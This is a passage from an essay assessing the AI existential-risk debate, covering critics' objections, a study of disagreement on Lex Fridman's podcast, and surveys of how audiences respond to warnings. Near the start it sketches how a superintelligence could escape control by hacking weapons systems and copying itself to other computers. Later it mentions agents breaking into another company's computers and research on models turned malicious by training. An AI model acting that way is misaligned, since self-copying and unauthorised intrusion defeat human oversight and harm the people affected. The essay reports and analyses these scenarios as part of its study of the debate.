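The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice that a machine was wiping them out and turn it off. By 2023 he was himself calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mostly of people who misuse it. Their earlier remarks suggest this argument:

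1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, let it have access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

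Swoboda and colleagues think only the first checkpoint offers much hope. Once a superintelligence existed, it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers. Stopping before that point would require people to recognise that the next system was dangerous and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. OpenAI paused alone, and only briefly, after the Hugging Face attack.

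Their answer on the later checkpoints depends on the machine already having all these abilities. If AI improves gradually, people will meet weaker systems first and may be able to catch and study them.

The argument hardly conflicts with the public case, because Soares also advises "Don't build one." People can have the power to prevent a disaster and not use it, so the argument is a better reply to someone who thinks disaster is inevitable than to someone who is asking people to act.

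### Science or religion

Critics who call AI doom a myth often compare it to a religion, as the technology investor Marc Andreessen did on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), Andreessen holds that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary proof, but that its supporters offer nothing anyone could test. He also finds the story contradictory, because the machine is clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly.

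The second complaint is weaker, because the orthogonality thesis, that great intelligence can go with a worthless goal, already answers it. The first complaint is partly right, since nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. But researchers can test parts of the argument. For example, Evans's group tested whether training on faulty code makes a model malicious, and the result could have been negative.

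Price would reject the demand for extraordinary proof. His slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. They had no large statistical trials to support this. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay. The company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died.

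Andreessen and Price are answering different questions, so one can doubt that AI will destroy humanity, as Andreessen does, and still want somebody to check, as Price does. The low bar is a reason to take a warning seriously, but it doesn't determine how much to give up because of it. Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough standard for AI. But airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, and it isn't clear what would count as one flight for AI.

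### Vallor on intelligence and responsibility

The Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman". OpenAI's stated aim is to build systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Vallor says this leaves out the intelligent things people do that have no market price, such as playing with a child. She argues that a machine that completes tasks faster than we do is no more superhuman than a forklift that lifts more than we can. When she put this to Bengio at a conference in 2023, he replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" She concluded that they disagreed about human beings, not about what AI could do.

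In her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor compares a language model to a mirror, with human data as the light. She says a reflection of a mind doesn't think, just as a reflection of a flame doesn't burn. She adds that AI can only reproduce patterns from the past.

She also thinks the usual story hides human responsibility. OxTalks (2023) advertised her March 2023 talk at Oxford as a call to rethink existential risk in a way that takes more account of human freedom. In a passage from her book quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she says that "we are the source of the danger to ourselves from AI", and that this is good news because it means we can resist. The danger she has in mind is that people who leave moral decisions to machines will get out of practice at making them. According to the magazine Comment, she calls this "moral deskilling".

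Russell's argument doesn't depend on a machine having a mind like ours, so AI could be dangerous even if Vallor is right about minds. She would probably agree, since she told Darwin College that today's AI tools not being conscious "doesn't mean that they are benign". The mirror comparison is less convincing as an account of what AI can do. A program trained on human games can win at chess, which a chess player's reflection can't do. AI systems have also solved new Mathematical Olympiad problems since her lecture.

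Her point about responsibility is a fair criticism of speakers who describe a takeover as if no one were causing it. It applies less to Soares and Christiano, who ask people to stop or slow down and so treat them as responsible for what happens.

### The charge of ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres say that hardly anyone has asked whether to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do most intellectual work as well as humans. They attribute the push to build it to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym in the title. These include longtermism and transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome people's biological limits. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies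 avoid accountability for harm to marginalised groups. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks, which engineers can test properly.

The accusation has some basis in the philosophy behind the public case. Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humans never reached a "posthuman" condition, and his calculations give enormous weight to simulated minds in other galaxies. People who reject those values can reasonably refuse to use them to judge how much present harm is acceptable.

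But the lecturers hardly mention this future, and someone who wants her grandchildren to survive can find their arguments worrying without subscribing to any of the seven movements. Disliking the movements also doesn't imply that AI is safe. In practice, Gebru and Torres are surprisingly close to Soares, who would also keep AI built for particular uses and stop attempts to build a system that can do everything.

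### Two lectures on what the debate leaves out

The political scientist Henry Farrell gave the Astor Lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026. The Blavatnik School of Government's notice for the lecture (2026) describes AI as a social technology, meaning a way of reorganising relations between people, like markets, bureaucracy and democracy. It says that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who fear it may replace us both overlook this. The point adds to the public case for existential risk more than it contradicts it. A bureaucracy can already take decisions away from people without having any desires, so AI used in the same way might disempower people without turning against them.

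The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked a London audience two weeks later whether we are having the wrong nightmares about AI. She mainly meant mass unemployment, not extinction, according to Fulbright's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026). She compared today's commentators to people who saw the first cars as horseless carriages and discussed speed and the end of manure in the streets, but failed to foresee traffic jams, air pollution and climate change. Her own fears are about trust and truth. Lawyers have submitted AI-written court filings that cite invented cases, and students read summaries instead of books. Technology companies might end up storing billions of people's iris scans, because people will need to prove they are human.

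Her history of the car is a good reason to look for dangers that nobody is discussing, but not to expect them to be small, since climate change turned out to be the largest of the car's effects. She also said that companies are selling us "a human on a chip" when AI is "a useful toaster". She meant that its strengths don't match human ones, which is true, but the comparison understates what AI can do. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

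### Motives and truth

In 2023 Gebru called the talk of existential risk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. *Nature* compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. Price objects that attacking people's motives is noise that decision-makers should try to ignore, "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice".

That exception matters a lot in public lectures. It is reasonable to ask what a speaker might gain when listeners have to take a claim on trust, such as Hinton's 20-year forecast. But a bad motive doesn't make any step false in an argument that listeners can check step by step.

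People on both sides have a stake in the debate. Nick Clegg was a senior Meta executive when he said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention. Andreessen invests in technology companies, while Uuk and Price have both worked for organisations that exist partly because of the danger. A commercial motive also doesn't seem to fully explain the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues note that a company that frightened the public to avoid regulation would be taking a big risk, because frightened people tend to demand more regulation.

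### What the two sides disagree about

If the dispute were mainly ideological, we might expect the two sides to differ mostly in their values. Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, and a third combined the results. The models then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them, which produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

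For 76 per cent of these conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise of the argument unstated. Yampolskiy, for example, argued that controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. His unstated premise was that nobody has ever done this with complex software. Guests stated about 90 per cent of their factual premises but less than 60 per cent of their value judgements.

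The models paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. In 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models then searched for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table compares how common each kind of premise was with how often it was a root of disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
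|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people can invent countermeasures, as they usually do, when a disaster allows no second chance.

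These results come from one podcast, which has one host and favours scientific and technical arguments. Guests may not have discussed the value questions that divide philosophers, such as whether it is good to create happy people. The method can pick up disagreements about values when they arise, since value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements in the podcast's discussions of AI companions.

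The reliance on language models is a bigger worry. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against model-written summaries, not the interviews. They also didn't check the later comparison of one guest's argument with another's. And an unstated premise is a guess at what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to be coherent, so the figure of 76 per cent depends partly on how readily the models supply such premises.

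The study also can't rule out ideology as a deeper cause, because Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave and make no claim about why they gave them. Someone who longs for a posthuman future, or who distrusts the people who do, may find one forecast more believable for that reason, and the disagreement would still appear to be about forecasts.

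## What audiences believe after hearing the arguments

Unlike most guests on Fridman's podcast, most people in a lecture audience don't talk about AI for a living. Several researchers have measured what such people think before and after they encounter the case for existential risk. On average, they become somewhat more worried, at least for the next few minutes, but it is much less clear that the quality of the arguments causes the change.

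### Before and after the Harvard talk

Soares's Harvard audience took the same anonymous poll just before and just after the event. Of about 180 people, 129 answered the first poll and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The main question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment, was the one AI Impacts had put to researchers, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Respondents picked one of seven probability ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

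The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the median instead, which rose from 50 to 70 per cent and makes the change look about three times as large. The ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide, so the median could only stay the same or jump. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change, in points |
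|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing of the arguments before. The newcomers changed their estimates most, although all the groups had started with similar ones. The obvious explanation is that people who already knew the arguments had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have got more out of Kestin's objections, for instance that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, and the paper calls this weak evidence. Another problem is that the poll asked about familiarity only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might well have decided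 that they had known only "a little".

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answers also rose, from 17 to 28 per cent, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It might be, but listening to a fluent speaker for an hour could make people more confident whether or not he was right.

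The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Earlier polling by the research group Rethink Priorities found that the median American put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 per cent, and that the most common answer was about 1 per cent.

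The added wording about companies carrying on unimpeded probably pushed both figures up, but it can't explain the rise, since people read the same words both times. The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure this audience's p(doom), because someone could give that answer and still think the real danger is small if they expect governments to step in.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of changes is 3,734 times more likely on their best-fitting hypothesis than if people had been equally likely to raise or lower their numbers. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the rise, but the calculation doesn't rule out social pressure, which they acknowledge may have led people to report higher numbers after an hour of hearing that AI would kill them. It also doesn't account for the 40 people who answered the first poll but not the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early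 or skip the second poll, the average change is too high.

The study also had no control group of similar people who heard something else, so we can't tell how much any thoughtful hour on AI would have changed people's views. Soares and his host are the paper's only authors. The paper lists self-selection, wording and social pressure as limitations, but not the missing control group or Soares's stake in the result.

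### Articles, videos and a "Doomsday" packet

In an older study, much less material produced a rise of about the same size. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of such risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read a news article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

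This study had no control group either. It also reports that the material raised "awareness" in 26 to 64 per cent of participants, depending on the item. The researchers asked people twice to list the events most likely to cause extinction, and counted a success whenever AI ranked higher the second time or appeared for the first time. They treated a fall in someone's estimate as "no effect", the same as no change. This measure can't fall below zero, and it would show some success even if people answered at random. The average rise of 6.8 points doesn't have this fault, so it is the better figure.

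Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even less reliable, because people who have just read warnings can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for safe AI, participants spent an average of about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent said they were more in favour of federal regulation.

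The newest experiment has a better design. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, as critics of AI hype often assume. Between January and May 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 815 Americans to read one of five packets and questioned them before and after. Four packets contained neutral explainers about either language models or recommendation systems, each in two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, which 97 people read, contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The researchers called it "Doomsday" and included it to check that a single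 reading could change people's views at all.

The Doomsday packet shifted readers' views substantially, while the choice between human and mechanical wording made little or no difference. Readers of the packet also began to describe chatbots in more human terms. A lecturer's message therefore probably matters much more than whether he says that a model "wants" something. But the experiment tested human wording only in neutral texts, so this may not hold for Hinton's talk of alien beings, which comes in the middle of a warning.

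Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers with readers of neutral texts, a comparison the Harvard poll lacked. They also dropped anyone who failed a reading test, so their participants had at least taken in the text. But they asked about topics such as losing control of AI, the replacement of human workers and the value of safety testing, and didn't ask for a probability of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction, which also assigned people at random, likewise found that a few headlines raise belief in a catastrophe. It now seems fairly well established that people are more worried straight after reading a warning.

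### An argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls from 2024 on how people respond to arguments about AI risk. The polls included about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

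In the largest poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 points. The Existential Risk Observatory counts falls as no effect, so by its method the success rate would be 20 per cent.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, announcing an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but then argued only that AI might contribute a lot to the production of music. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk, ahead of two genuine arguments. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from an irrelevant one.

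A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* offered the kinder reading that people may have rated the dummy argument on whether AI will contribute to music, which it argued quite well. This seems plausible, and it would make the "compelling" scores close to useless for all eleven arguments, because nobody knows which conclusion a participant had in mind.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, which is a problem for speakers who rely on surveys and signed statements. But the text mentioned that experts gave extinction a chance of, for example, 5 per cent, and a reader of the post pointed out that this is lower than what many participants already believed. Their average starting estimate was 24 per cent and their median was 11. Someone who had just said 20 per cent could sensibly lower their estimate after learning that experts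 say 5, so the result may show that people trust experts.

Estimates rose most after arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as the speed of change or the spread of catastrophic tools. They rose less after arguments about a second intelligent species or capable AI agents with the wrong goals, the kind Hinton and Soares mainly rely on. This ranking is unreliable because the 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, about 45 each. At the average rate, only nine of those 45 would have raised their estimates, so a few different answers could reorder the list.

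The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. With a slider, more people raised their estimates and more lowered them, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. When the choices were buttons for ranges, including "under 1%", people started with much lower estimates, which fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that people give far smaller numbers when they can answer in odds.

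### Hearing the other side

In the first of AI Impacts' polls, counterarguments were listed under the arguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, seven raised it and 12 did not change it, often after saying they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in later rounds estimates rose overall. The rounds were small and involved different people, but the first result still deserves attention because three times as many participants lowered their estimate as raised it.

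A reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel its effect or reverse the direction again. Something like this happened at Harvard, where Soares answered Kestin's objections and estimates still rose. The audience may have found his answers good. Speaking last may also be an advantage, in which case a format that always lets the guest answer would favour the guest.

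On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a formal debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 per cent said they were willing to change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points to LeCun and Mitchell, who won under the rules, although most of the audience still agreed with the motion.

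Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is a net swing, which can't show how many people changed their minds. The swing would be the same if 20 per cent had moved one way and 23 per cent the other. The count is also doubtful. The voting system reportedly broke down, so people voted later by email, and in another account, support fell by 6 points. Nobody has said how many people replied. The vote is good evidence that two well-known scientists failed to win more support from an audience that already mostly agreed with them, but poor evidence of anything more precise.

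### Why people reject the warning

The Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority gave researchers a convenient survey question. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, surveyed a new sample of 1,101 people and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one. The last column of the table matches each reason to a step of the public case.

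| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Step it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | action |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | probability |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | capability |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% | conflict |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | action |
| AI isn't clever, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% | capability and conflict |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% | probability |
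| AI has no body | 0.6% | capability |

The most common objection was that nuclear war, pandemics or climate change were worse or more urgent. The sentence itself may have prompted some of these replies, because it invites the comparison. One respondent wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". A person can think that and still want strict rules for AI. Roughly speaking, under-30s were more likely than older people to put other problems first (43 per cent against 28). Hardly anyone raised the objections that philosophers discuss, such as that extinction would be no great loss or that expected value breaks down for tiny probabilities.

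Lecturers have answers to most of the remaining reasons. Russell's account of badly chosen objectives is a reply to people who think a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. Events have weakened some of the others. In 2023, one respondent thought the danger was far off because Siri couldn't take down a text message properly, and another was sure that companies "can control exactly what it does". Both claims would be harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face.

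A lecture that answered every item in the table might not persuade these people. As Rethink Priorities points out, people may think of a reason for an opinion after they have formed it, and someone who loses one reason can find another. The poll didn't test this, which would have required giving people the answers and seeing whether they changed their minds.

### Convincing people and getting them to act

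A speaker may care less about how likely the audience thinks catastrophe is than about whether anyone writes to their representative. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would move people to act. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and their stated aim is to mobilise the public so that governments regulate AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four short messages at a time, drawn at random from a list of 18 (three on each of six themes). They asked which of the four would make each person most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which least likely. Each person did this 15 times.

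Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, with inequality and mental health lower. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Forced choices are a good way to find out which message people prefer, because nobody can give everything top marks. But a ranking doesn't show whether the last-placed message puts people off or just moves them less than the others. Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. Mental health ranked low because of one odd line about an AI therapist, and scored about average with that line removed. Different sentences about extinction might have done better too.

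The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they signed anything. The researchers' focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor showing of existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of anything comparable in their own lives. They admit they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. A simpler possible explanation is that the survey asked what would make people act, and a person can accept that AI might kill everyone without seeing how a petition would help.

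The result doesn't contradict the Harvard poll, because the two measured different things. Soares's audience reported a higher probability, but nobody measured whether they did anything as a result. Trippenbach and his colleagues measured which appeals people think would motivate them, not what they believe. They advise campaigners to start from jobs and children and press for measures such as safety testing and independent audits, which might later reduce catastrophic risks as well. They concede that such a campaign could also stall at age limits for chatbots. And recruiting people through worries about their jobs doesn't give them any reason to believe in an AI takeover.

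### What a change of mind proves

These studies can show how much a presentation changes what people say, and which people it changes, but not whether the arguments are sound. Printing objections below the arguments in AI Impacts' first poll didn't make those arguments any worse, yet the same sort of people moved in opposite directions. LeCun's side gained a few points at the Munk Debate and Soares gained a few at Harvard, though they can't both be right about the danger.

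People may not quite believe the probabilities they give, either. The reader who explained the expert-opinion result also remarked that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction. In the surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social priorities, which is surprisingly low for a risk with odds like that. A rise from 13 to 20 per cent on a questionnaire may reflect a real change of outlook, or may just express alarm.

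We also don't know how long the effect lasts. In the Harvard poll, AI Impacts' polls and the Doomsday experiment, respondents answered all the questions in one session. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't test duration, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, its 6.8-point effect would shrink to about 3.5 points.

A better study would start with people who hadn't chosen to come. Researchers with no stake in the answer would pay a cross-section of the public to attend one of several lectures, assigned at random. Some would hear the case for existential risk, some the case against, and some both, with the order of the speakers varied. Others would hear an equally good lecture about something else. Half of each group would answer questions only afterwards, in case answering beforehand affects how people listen. Everyone could give odds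 such as one in a million.

The groups would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

16 × (s ÷ d)²,

where s is the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how widely they vary, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If s is 25 points, which is a guess, a study needs 400 people per group to detect a difference of 5 points reliably. To detect AI Impacts' 1.3 points it would need about 5,900. Comparing each person's answers before and after would bring these numbers down, but 45 people per argument is still far too few.

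The researchers would ask everyone again after three months. They would also look at what people had done, such as whether they had given part of their fee to charity and to which one, and test whether they could state the argument and the best objection to it in their own words.

The most useful addition would be another comparison lecture, following the one about music. One group would hear the same speaker make the same case with a vital step missing. For instance, the talk might go from misbehaving software straight to human extinction without explaining why nobody could stop the machine. If that version persuaded as many people as the complete one, the missing step can't have been what convinced them.
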